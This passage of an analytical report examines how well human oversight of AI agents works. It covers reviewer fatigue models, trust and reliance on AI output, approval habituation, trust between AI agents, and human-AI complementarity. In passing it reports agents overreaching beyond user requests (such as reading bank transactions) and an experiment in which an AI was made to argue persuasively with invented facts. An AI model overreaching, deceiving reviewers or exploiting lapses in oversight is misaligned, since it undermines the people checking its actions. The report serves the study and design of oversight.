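Finally, suppose the filter picks 80 actions at random. About 53 of them are dangerous, and the reviewer misses 36% of those, or 19. Another 30 dangerous actions run unchecked. In total, 49 of the 83 dangerous actions go undetected, or 59%, which is worse than checking everything.

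So reviewer fatigue alone does not make less checking safer. The filter must also be fairly good at picking the dangerous actions. With these numbers, at least 63 of the 80 actions it selects must be dangerous before the shorter queue is safer, whereas random selection would yield 53. *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), a simulation of approval prompts, also found that fewer prompts helped only if the ones that mattered remained, and that the ranking of its policies changed with the assumed fatigue.

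The result depends as much on the slope as on the filter. The table repeats the calculation with gentler slopes and adds a good but imperfect filter that selects 80 actions, including 70 of the 83 dangerous ones.

| Loss per check after the 25th | Check all 125 | Check 80, perfect filter | Check 80, good filter | Check 80 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 52% | 38% | 46% | 59% |
| 1 point | 39% | 22% | 32% | 48% |
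| 0.5 points | 20% | 13% | 24% | 42% |

At half a point per check, checking everything works better than using the good filter. A manager using this model would need to know both the slope and the quality of the filter, because a change in either can reverse the recommendation.

Turan's filter had trouble with the hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. It is also debatable which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

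Few workplaces would keep an agent if two-thirds of its proposals were dangerous. A good filter helps far more when dangerous actions are rare. If only five of the 125 actions were dangerous, a perfect filter would send just those five to a fresh reviewer, who would catch them all, while a reviewer who checked everything would still miss about half. But finding five dangerous actions among 125 is harder than finding 83, and a filter that missed two of the five would let 40% of the dangerous actions through without review.

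In this model, sorting the queue to put dangerous actions first is an alternative to checking less. Even at the 20% floor, the reviewer catches some dangerous actions, so an extra check does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action in the queue. If the reviewer checked all 125 actions in this order, 37% of the dangerous ones would get through, about the same as with the perfect filter. Sorting works only if the actions can wait, and an agent stopped in the middle of a task often can't.

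Splitting the queue between two reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, would cut the figure from 52% to 23%, a larger reduction than either measure achieves. One reviewer who took a break halfway and came back completely fresh would achieve the same reduction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise the signs of fatigue. They argue from earlier research on automation and do not test these measures on reviewers of AI agents. At least in Turan's model, rotation helps whether or not the filter works well.

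### How fast people really decline

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on image classification. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a program that decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image. Their simulated expert improves at first and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one set of tests, experts' accuracy peaked at 80–100% and could fall to 40–50%. The expert starts each new session rested, to represent a night's sleep.

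When Zhang and colleagues assumed hardly any fatigue, dividing the images between the expert and the AI worked no better than giving them all to one of the two. When they assumed normal or rapid fatigue, dividing the images worked better than either alternative. Much of the benefit of sharing the work therefore came from the fatigue they assumed.

They also compared their curves with a measured one. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading, the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled cases fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated expert this decline, and their program still did better than its competitors. However, the test used images of colon tissue, so only the shape of the decline came from the mammogram study.

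Unlike Turan's reader, the measured reader starts well below perfection, and loses an average of 0.12 percentage points per reading, about one seventeenth of Turan's two points. If this reader reviews the 125 actions and keeps declining at the same rate to the end of the queue, the recommendation changes. Checking everything lets 29% of the danger through, and so does checking 80 actions chosen by a perfect filter. With the good filter, 38% gets through. The shorter queue still saves a third of the reviewer's time, but it no longer makes the work safer.

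Findings about reading mammograms may not apply to reviewing a coding agent's commands, and one study is weak evidence for any slope. Other research on radiologists does not settle the question. A decline in detection over a long search task is called a *vigilance decrement*, and researchers have believed in it for more than 70 years. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for it in six earlier radiology experiments, each with 8 to 22 participants who read between 27 and 100 cases in a session. The experimenters had "enriched" the material with far more abnormal images than a clinic would normally see.

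*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a large controlled study in working clinics, found that overall accuracy rose with time on task and that readers raised fewer false alarms. These experts chose their own pace and breaks. According to the study, the laboratory research that led to limits on how long a reader may work without stopping gave people little control over how fast the images appeared. It recommends replacing those limits with uninterrupted sessions whose length the expert chooses.

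This makes control over pace a separate variable in AI oversight. An employee working through a folder of drafts can largely set the pace, like the clinic reader. One who gets a prompt whenever an agent stops for permission has much less control and may be more like the laboratory participants. Neither Turan's equation nor the one in *HAAS* accounts for this difference.

### What railways and airlines measure

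Transport companies use fatigue models to plan shifts. One of these, SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness), has been tested in a way that no model of AI oversight has yet been. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation* describes the model as combining the need for sleep that builds up while a person is awake, the daily rhythm of the body clock, and the grogginess that follows waking. The sleep data can come from a wristband.

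The result is an alertness score between 0 and 100. Users disagree on how to interpret it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, treats scores below 70 as a sign of high risk. *Forecasting crew fatigue risk on international flights under different policies in China* says that SAFTE sets no acceptable level of alertness and that comparing schedules is better than applying a threshold. Comparison is also the more defensible way to use a simulation of oversight policies.

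The strongest evidence for SAFTE comes from the railways. Researchers compared its predictions with records of 1,400 accidents and found a link with the risk of accidents that investigators had attributed to human factors. *Applying mathematical models to predict resident physician performance and alertness* reports a linear relation for train operators between worse predicted performance and more frequent and more expensive accidents. It adds that such comparisons with risk in real work are rare. In aviation, SAFTE's predictions correlated with reaction times and attention lapses in a standard test.

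*Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* compared Brazilian aircrew's ratings of their own fatigue, on a scale from 1 to 7, with scores from the SAFTE software. The software's score fell only from about 97.8% at the lowest fatigue rating to about 93.7% at the highest. A scheduler who relied on the software would have seen almost no difference between crews who felt fresh and crews who felt exhausted. Self-ratings can also be wrong, but the study advises against using the software alone to rule out fatigue.

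Even a perfect version of SAFTE could not supply the slope in Turan's equation, because its inputs in the undersea study were sleep, hours awake, the body clock and exposure to light, not the number of decisions made. A reviewer who slept well would get much the same score at eleven in the morning after five approvals as after 300. *HAAS* and Turan's model, by contrast, leave out sleep and the time of day. An organisation whose reviewers work night shifts would need to consider both kinds of fatigue, but these studies offer no way to combine them.

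### People who approve an agent's actions

The most relevant evidence comes from studies of people overseeing AI agents, most of them published in the second half of 2026. Turan's curve starts with the reviewer at a 100% catch rate. Turan concedes that this is optimistic, and these studies suggest that it is very optimistic.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the agent may send an auditor summary totals only, but the file it wants to send contains the full invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt:

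| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

With the barest prompt, people caught fewer than half of the unsafe requests. The session took about 20 minutes, so tiredness can explain little of this. Showing them the fullest evidence raised the catch rate by 31 points, much more than the 12 points that the mammogram readers lost over 100 readings. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

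A better prompt also takes longer to read. For 125 actions, the barest prompt would take about 35 minutes and the best one about 70. Turan's model would assign both the same fatigue, which is a problem if fatigue depends on time rather than the number of decisions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came close to testing Turan's idea directly. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants decided on all 18 actions. Others saw only ten picked out by an AI model, including all seven that went too far.

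Participants who saw a filtered queue of ten actions blocked 53.9% of the overreach, while those who saw all 18 actions blocked 59.6%, even though the filter had removed no bad actions. A session of about 11 minutes is too short to show what happens after 200 prompts, so this is weak evidence against Turan's curve. It does show that shortening the queue is not enough to make people careful.

Another group wrote general rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. They received 10.9 prompts on average and did worst, blocking about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on everything. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

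Over longer periods, reviewers do seem to become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the proposed changes in the first half of their time and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell.

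Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving and looked less closely. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits that explanation. But the study did not measure the quality of the code. The agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

Whatever the cause, a drift over seven months is a different process from tiring in an afternoon. Neither a night's sleep nor the breaks that restore a worker in *HAAS* would undo it, so a simulation that resets its reviewer every morning leaves it out.

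Reviewers can also improve during a session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, which passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28% of these defects in the first round. They were then shown how their solutions had done, and they fixed 51% in the second round. If fatigue were the main influence, the second round should have been worse, so feedback probably outweighed it here. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only one or two hidden defects per person.

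Participants were usually confident in solutions whose hidden defects they had missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of these cases. Smartwatch measurements of heart and breathing did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

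Some people respond to too many prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking permission rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watch an agent depends on time and fatigue, as well as on the risk and their trust in the agent.

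Turan's reviewer never gives up in this way and still catches one dangerous action in five after hundreds of checks. If the reviewer switched to automatic approval after the 65th check, full checking would let through 61% of the danger instead of 52%. With the perfect filter, the share would rise less, from 38% to 41%, because only 15 actions would remain to be checked after that point. An oversight policy that produces hundreds of prompts therefore carries the risk that the reviewer will start approving everything, which none of these fatigue equations includes.

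None of the experiments followed the same people through hundreds of approvals in a day, with known mistakes at known places in the queue. Fitting Turan's curve would require such data, and Turan names a study of real reviewers as the obvious next step. Until someone runs one, the capacity of 25 and the two-point slope are guesses, and an organisation using such a model should at least simulate a reviewer who starts at 50% and hardly declines.

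## Trust and reliance on the AI

A well-rested reviewer may still approve a bad draft because they expect the AI to be right. *HAAS* represents that expectation as a trust score, which goes up when the AI succeeds and down when it fails. But the outcome of an oversight policy depends on how much reviewers rely on the AI, which does not always follow from how much they trust it.

An employee in the complaints office over-relies on the AI by approving its letter promising a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one, and under-relies on it by rewriting a letter that was already correct. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, uses the terms this way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which looks at teams answering questions with AI help, counts over-reliance only when people had the right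 answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. By that narrower definition, an employee who approves a bad letter without first forming a view has not over-relied, so over-reliance rates from different studies are not always comparable.

### The trust rule in *HAAS*

Pelechano and colleagues give the simulated person a trust score between 0 and 1 and update it after each piece of AI work:

after an error: new trust = old trust − 0.08

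after a success: new trust = old trust + 0.02

Trust cannot fall below 0.35. There is also a damping factor of 0.60, but the team does not explain how it enters the calculation.

If we ignore damping and the floor, one error cancels four successes. If the AI's error rate is e, the average change in trust per task is 0.02 × (1 − e) − 0.08 × e, which simplifies to 0.02 − 0.10e and is zero when e is 0.20. Trust therefore tends to rise if the AI errs on less than 20% of tasks and to fall if it errs on more.

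The 20% threshold comes entirely from the two numbers the modellers chose. They made the penalty larger than the gain because earlier research found that people lose trust faster than they regain it, but that finding does not imply a ratio of four to one. With a penalty of 0.04 the threshold would be 33%, and with 0.18 it would be 10%. Damping both steps equally would leave it at 20%, whereas damping only the penalty would raise it to 29%. The modellers also do not say how low a quality score must be to count as an error.

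If an AI's error rate is below the threshold, trust in it eventually reaches the maximum, whether the AI is good or mediocre. Starting from a trust of 0.5, an AI that errs 5% of the time reaches full trust after about 33 tasks, and one that errs 15% of the time gets there after about 100. A standard run has only 32 subtasks, so the difference in trust between the two depends partly on the length of the run.

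In *HAAS*, low trust raises the cost of the Supervised and Autonomous modes. Pelechano and colleagues describe no mechanism by which high trust leads a person to approve bad work. The formula for a supervisor's share of the labour depends only on the task and the person's fatigue, not on trust. Yet Muir and Moray found that operators of a simulated pasteurising plant used the automation more when they trusted it and also monitored it less. *HAAS* includes a version of the first effect but omits the second, so it models the benefits of trust without its dangers.

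Pelechano and colleagues also switched off the trust rule, in the same test they used for fatigue:

| | Software, with trust rule | Software, without | Manufacturing, with trust rule | Manufacturing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per cycle | €791 | €679 | €604 | €541 |
| Hours per cycle | 24.7 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 23.0 |
| Fatigue | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.841 |
| Quality | 0.456 | 0.465 | 0.451 | 0.455 |

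Removing the trust rule cut cost by 14% in software and 10% in manufacturing, probably because AI-led work no longer carried a surcharge for low trust. The team describes the effect of trust as smaller than that of fatigue or the governance rules, which is true of regret but not of cost in software. In software, removing the trust rule saved €111 per cycle, while removing the fatigue rule added about €35. Removing the governance rules saved €7 in this test and €94 in the main comparison with 30 seeds. The large gap between the two governance figures is a reason to treat all these figures as rough.

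The simulation doesn't count the mistakes that a trusting person lets through, so more trust was almost bound to improve its results. A manager could mistake this result for a reason to persuade staff to trust the AI more.

### Trust models fitted to people

Other researchers have estimated trust rules from people's ratings. In 1992 Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurising plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or be controlled by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), the participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when one failed, on trials 26 and 40.

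*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives the core of Lee and Moray's model as:

new trust = φ × old trust + A × performance

Here φ sets how much of the old trust carries over, and A sets how much the latest performance counts. If φ were 0.9, only 35% of a bad trial's effect would remain ten trials later. In *HAAS*, the effect of an error never fades, and only later successes can offset it. Lee and Moray also suggested that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the machine against confidence in their own ability. *HAAS* has no self-confidence score, so it cannot represent a novice and an expert who trust the AI equally but rely on it differently.

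Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with 75 people, who had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants made a choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, chose again, learned whether they were right and rated their trust. Failures changed trust more than successes did, as *HAAS* assumes. But a bad recommendation lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong, and a good one raised it more when the person's first choice had been wrong. A fixed penalty of 0.08 does not account for these differences.

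Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model represents trust as a *beta distribution*, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

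predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a usually larger amount to β. If α starts at 6 and β at 4, trust starts at 0.60. If a success adds 1 and a failure adds 4, a success raises trust to 0.64, while a failure lowers it to 0.43. After much more experience, with α at 60 and β at 40, the same failure would lower trust only from 0.60 to 0.58. Trust therefore settles at a level that depends on the AI's reliability.

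The table compares the two rules in the long run, giving a failure four times the weight of a success in both:

| AI's error rate | *HAAS* rule, before damping | Guo and Yang's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 20% | No tendency up or down | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.35, the floor | 0.37 |

The rules produce nearly the same results when the AI is poor but different results when it is fairly good, which is also when over-reliance is most likely to be a problem.

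Guo and Yang's predictions of trust were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. That accuracy required each person's first ten ratings and another rating every ten trials. They also found three types of user: most people's trust followed the model, some people's swung up and down, and four of the 39 reported very low trust in the drones almost throughout. In *HAAS*, trust cannot fall below 0.35, so it cannot represent such people, although one reviewer in ten who rewrites everything would matter a great deal to a real team.

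Newer models allow for more of these differences. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, collected trust responses from 51 people supervising an autonomous system. In their model, trust responds differently to good and bad performance. The model also allows for supervisors who hear from the system only occasionally, and has separate parameters for different groups of users. *A race to belief* (2025) asked 102 Colombian university students to choose between an AI and a human source of information in 30 hypothetical scenarios. The students favoured the AI on factual questions and people on social ones. An employee in the complaints office might similarly trust the AI to calculate a refund but not to write an apology, a difference that a single overall trust score would not show.

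These models predict how people rate a system or which source they prefer, but not whether someone will approve a particular piece of bad work.

### How often people accept wrong output

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured acceptance directly. In one of their experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice from an AI on five of them. For the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. The fifth was a question that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence, and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the AI, these shares gave up their correct answer:

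| AI's record on the first four questions | Students learned the correct answer each time | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the AI's good record led two thirds of the students to abandon a correct answer. *HAAS* leaves out this effect. Without feedback, the AI's record made no statistically reliable difference (38% versus 48%).

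The 67% figure is probably high for ordinary office work. Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, whereas a drafting agent does not usually argue for its mistakes. When the AI gave only a one-line hint, the shares with feedback were 25% and 6%.

What people reported about the AI also differed from what they did. In another of the experiments, students without feedback rated how often the AI was wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the always-wrong AI 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. Yet on a question they were unsure about, 89% adopted the always-wrong AI's answer and 90% adopted the always-right AI's. A trust survey would have detected a difference that had no effect on reliance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) suggests a better structure for a model by separately examining whether evidence changes a person's belief, how far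 the belief moves and how that belief relates to what the person delegates.

The trust rule in *HAAS* assumes that the person learns of every error immediately. Guo and Yang make the same assumption and list it as a limitation. If unnoticed errors count as successes, the AI error rate below which trust grows in *HAAS* becomes 20% divided by the share of errors the person notices. A reviewer who notices half the errors would keep gaining trust until the AI erred 40% of the time, and one who notices a quarter would keep gaining it until the AI erred 80% of the time. If higher trust then led the reviewer to check less, they would notice even fewer errors, and trust would rise further. *HAAS* cannot produce this feedback loop because trust has no effect on checking in the model. Mitchell and colleagues describe one way errors go unnoticed, citing studies in which people took fluent writing or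 citations as a sign of accuracy.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A simulation needs both rates. If the complaints reviewer behaved this way with 90 good drafts and ten bad ones, they would approve about six bad drafts and reject about 21 good ones. If greater trust raised both rates by ten percentage points, they would approve about seven bad drafts and reject about 12 good ones. The greater trust would help only if approving one more bad draft did less harm than rejecting nine more good ones.

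People do not always respond to errors as strongly as the trust rule implies. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use it to win $0.50, and their average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. At the same success rate, that chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids fell much less than the chance's value, and people undervalued the best tool most. Participants had to write the prompt themselves, and some may have doubted their ability to do so. In *HAAS*, the same ten tasks would have raised trust by 0.10 with one failure, and lowered it by 0.10 with three and by 0.30 with five.

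Teams do not always over-rely on AI either. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes its teams as appropriately cautious but sometimes too conservative. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak ones followed bad advice. By contrast, in the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer. When participants were not paid for accuracy, those with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and they were more confident.

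How an organisation asks for a review also matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* compared several exercises meant to make reviewers think harder. Reviewers missed errors least often with one called Assumptions and most often with one called WhatIf. A model that derives reliance from trust alone could not represent this difference, even though managers can change the review procedure.

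### When AIs rely on one another

*HAAS* has only one AI, but many organisations use several that pass work to one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust between AIs by how much they spent to check a teammate. In the game, four agents each solve one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to check another's part, and any agent can submit the whole password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

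Three of the four agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script so that Chen could control when it made mistakes. Chen compared each model with a version of the same model with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, always-reliable teammate | Focus of checking after one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | Whole team |
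| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | Whole team |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | The teammate that failed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | The teammate that failed |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | No clear change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | Whole team |

Four of the models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% once a teammate had proved reliable. Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller drop for GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.

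The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the agent responsible, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart. In *HAAS*, two errors reduce trust by the same amount whenever they occur, unless trust is already at a limit.

GPT-5.1, which checked least, scored highest in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and scored lowest, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The game favours quick decisions because waiting can kill an agent. Extra checking would look better in an office where a day's delay does little harm. Chen ran each condition that included a history only five or ten times per model, and the results apply only to these six model versions.

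A simulation of a team of one person and four AIs would need 20 trust scores, one for each member's trust in each of the others. These scores may depend on more than performance. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites work in which both human and AI judges trusted the same text more when it was labelled as written by a human.

An organisation that has one AI review another's work before a person sees it should measure how much checking the reviewing AI still does after months of good results. Chen notes that agents' logs can show which agents check which others' work. The human reviewer may not notice if this checking declines, and may take agreement between the AIs as reassurance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people were more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

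## Skill and what a person adds to the AI's work

A rested and suitably sceptical reviewer can still add nothing if the AI is better at the task. A simulation therefore needs one rule for the result when a person and an AI work on the same task and another for how the person's ability changes over time, and either rule can determine which oversight policy performs best.

### A bonus for working together

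*HAAS* adds what Pelechano and colleagues call a synergy bonus to the quality of work that a person and an AI share. The bonus depends on how they split the work and on the subtask's technical depth. Pelechano and colleagues give neither its size nor any measurement behind it, so part of the benefit of shared work in *HAAS* is an assumption.

The size of the bonus matters because the simulated person does much worse work than the AI, scoring 0.17 for quality in software against the AI's 0.51. If the program weights the scores by each side's share of the work, a supervisor who does 20% of a subtask lowers its quality to 0.44. The bonus must then add 0.07 to match the AI working alone. Average quality in software fell from 0.50 to 0.46 when moderate rules moved much of the AI's work into Supervised mode, so the bonus probably did not cover the loss.

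A real supervisor is supposed to catch errors, and a different rule describes that:

share correct after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of drafts the AI gets right, c the share of bad drafts the reviewer corrects, and s the share of good drafts the reviewer spoils. In the complaints office, a is 90%. A reviewer who corrects 71% of the bad drafts and spoils none raises the share of correct replies to 97%, with no bonus.

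Review improves the result only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × s, where a is the share of AI drafts that are right, c is the share of bad drafts the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of good drafts the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must correct bad drafts at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil good ones. If it is right 99% of the time, they must do so at more than 99 times that rate. An organisation can count both kinds of change in its own records, but *HAAS* has no place to enter them.

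### A thousand simulated workers

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) simulates both the combined output of workers and AI and the workers' skills. Each of the 1,000 simulated workers has six skills, rated from 0 to 1, and starts out competent at part of the work. At every step, a worker faces a random task that requires certain levels of certain skills. The more difficult the task is and the further it exceeds the worker's skills, the more effort it takes and the more inclined the worker is to let an AI do it.

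Workers learn from each task as follows:

new skill = old skill + rate × (1 − old skill) × level the task requires

Workers' learning rate is 0.05 when they work alone and 0.00105 when they use the AI. Suppose a worker's skill is 0.50 and the task requires 0.80. Working alone raises the skill to 0.52, while using the AI raises it to 0.5004. The worker therefore learns as much from one unaided task as from about 48 tasks done with the AI.

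Relying on the AI also erodes skill, at a rate that Di Santi and Florida set between 0.002 and 0.004 in their main runs. They do not give the full formula. If the program subtracts the lower figure each time the worker uses the AI, the worker in the example loses nearly five times as much skill as they gain from the task. Di Santi and Florida describe all these rules as stylised and do not claim to estimate how fast real people lose skill.

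Their main measure compares the team with whichever member would do better alone:

gain = (team's score − better score alone) / better score alone

In their illustration, a person diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 92%. The gain over the AI alone is 0.12 / 0.80, or 0.15. A negative gain means the organisation would do better using only the stronger of the two.

They tested mixed use, in which workers start from an even chance of using the AI, in three settings with 20 seeds each:

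| Setting | How strongly AI use builds dependence | Rate of skill loss | Gain from mixed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0.2 | 0.004 | −0.083 |
| P1 | 0.6 | 0.003 | −0.006 |
| P2 | 0.4 | 0.002 | −0.028 |

The setting with the strongest dependence had the least bad result because workers there used the AI more, which brought their results closer to what the AI achieved alone. In P2, workers who always used the AI had a gain of exactly zero, and those who hardly used it had a gain of −0.265.

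Di Santi and Florida then reduced the rate of skill loss in P2 to zero to represent a perfect training programme. Average skill rose from 0.54 to the maximum of 1.00, but the gain from mixed use improved only from −0.028 to −0.021.

Their published figures suggest one reason. The team scored 0.979 when the gain was −0.021 and 0.972 when it was −0.028, which implies that the AI alone scored 1.0 both times. If 1.0 is the highest possible score, as it would be for accuracy, no team could have beaten this AI, however skilled its people were. We can therefore learn little from this test about the value of preserving skill when the AI makes mistakes.

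The two researchers also tested 2,640 further combinations of settings, including the AI's reliability. The gain was negative in all of them, and the researchers report a ceiling of about −0.068. That figure conflicts with their results for P1 and P2, which are closer to zero, and they do not explain the difference. The way the model combines output made a positive gain hard to reach.

### Why blending cannot beat the better of the two

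Whenever a simulated worker uses the AI, the task gets roughly the AI's score, and the worker's own ability adds nothing to it. The team's overall score is therefore a mixture of AI results and unaided human results. Let H be the person's score, A the AI's score, B the higher of the two, and w the person's share, between 0 and 1:

w × H + (1 − w) × A ≤ w × B + (1 − w) × B

w × B + (1 − w) × B = B

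Neither H nor A is greater than B, so a weighted average of the two cannot exceed B. Changing the rate of learning or skill loss changes H and w, but the average still cannot exceed B. The same limit would apply to a blended quality score in *HAAS* without the synergy bonus.

Di Santi and Florida then changed the score for assisted work to A + α × H × A, where α is the strength of the synergy between person and AI. They tried values of α from 0 to 2 in a new set of 1,215 runs. The gain was positive in 556 of them, or 46%, and peaked at 0.504. Positive gains appeared once α reached about 0.25.

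Synergy appears in the simulation because someone added a synergy term, so it is hardly a discovery about people. The useful lesson is that an organisation can spend heavily on keeping its staff skilled and see no improvement in its output if the workflow never uses what they know. For example, an employee who approves every draft contributes the same whether they are an expert or a novice.

The runs with an AI reliability of 0.9 showed no gain, however strong the synergy. Under the formula, any human skill should raise the score on an assisted task above the AI's own, so the program may cap scores in a way the paper does not describe.

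The algebra assumes that H and A are the same for every task, so it misses the gain from dividing tasks by skill. Suppose the complaints employee answers 90% of refund disputes correctly but only 50% of delivery questions, while the AI does the reverse. If the two kinds of letter are equally common, the employee and the AI each average 70%. Giving the refund disputes to the employee and the delivery questions to the AI raises accuracy to 90%. This gain depends on knowing who is better at each kind of letter, and an oversight policy can use that knowledge directly.

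Averaging can also be more accurate than either estimate alone when a person and an AI both estimate a number, because their errors may cancel out. Zilong Wang's *Recursive Organization Improvement* gives the formula for two independent estimates. If their error variances are v₁ and v₂, the best weighted average has an error variance of v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), which is smaller than either. Suppose an AI's estimates of repair times have an error variance of 1 and a mechanic's have an error variance of 4. Giving the AI's estimate 80% of the weight reduces the variance to 0.8, but weighting the two equally raises it to 1.25, which is worse than using the AI alone.

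The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made systematically different errors. But these groups pooled separate diagnoses, whereas most oversight policies have a person approve the AI's answer.

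### What experiments with people have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), the meta-analysis that Pelechano and colleagues cite, is the standard evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

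People with AI help did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.23. A firm that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff will therefore often see an improvement even when the AI alone would have done better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
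| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

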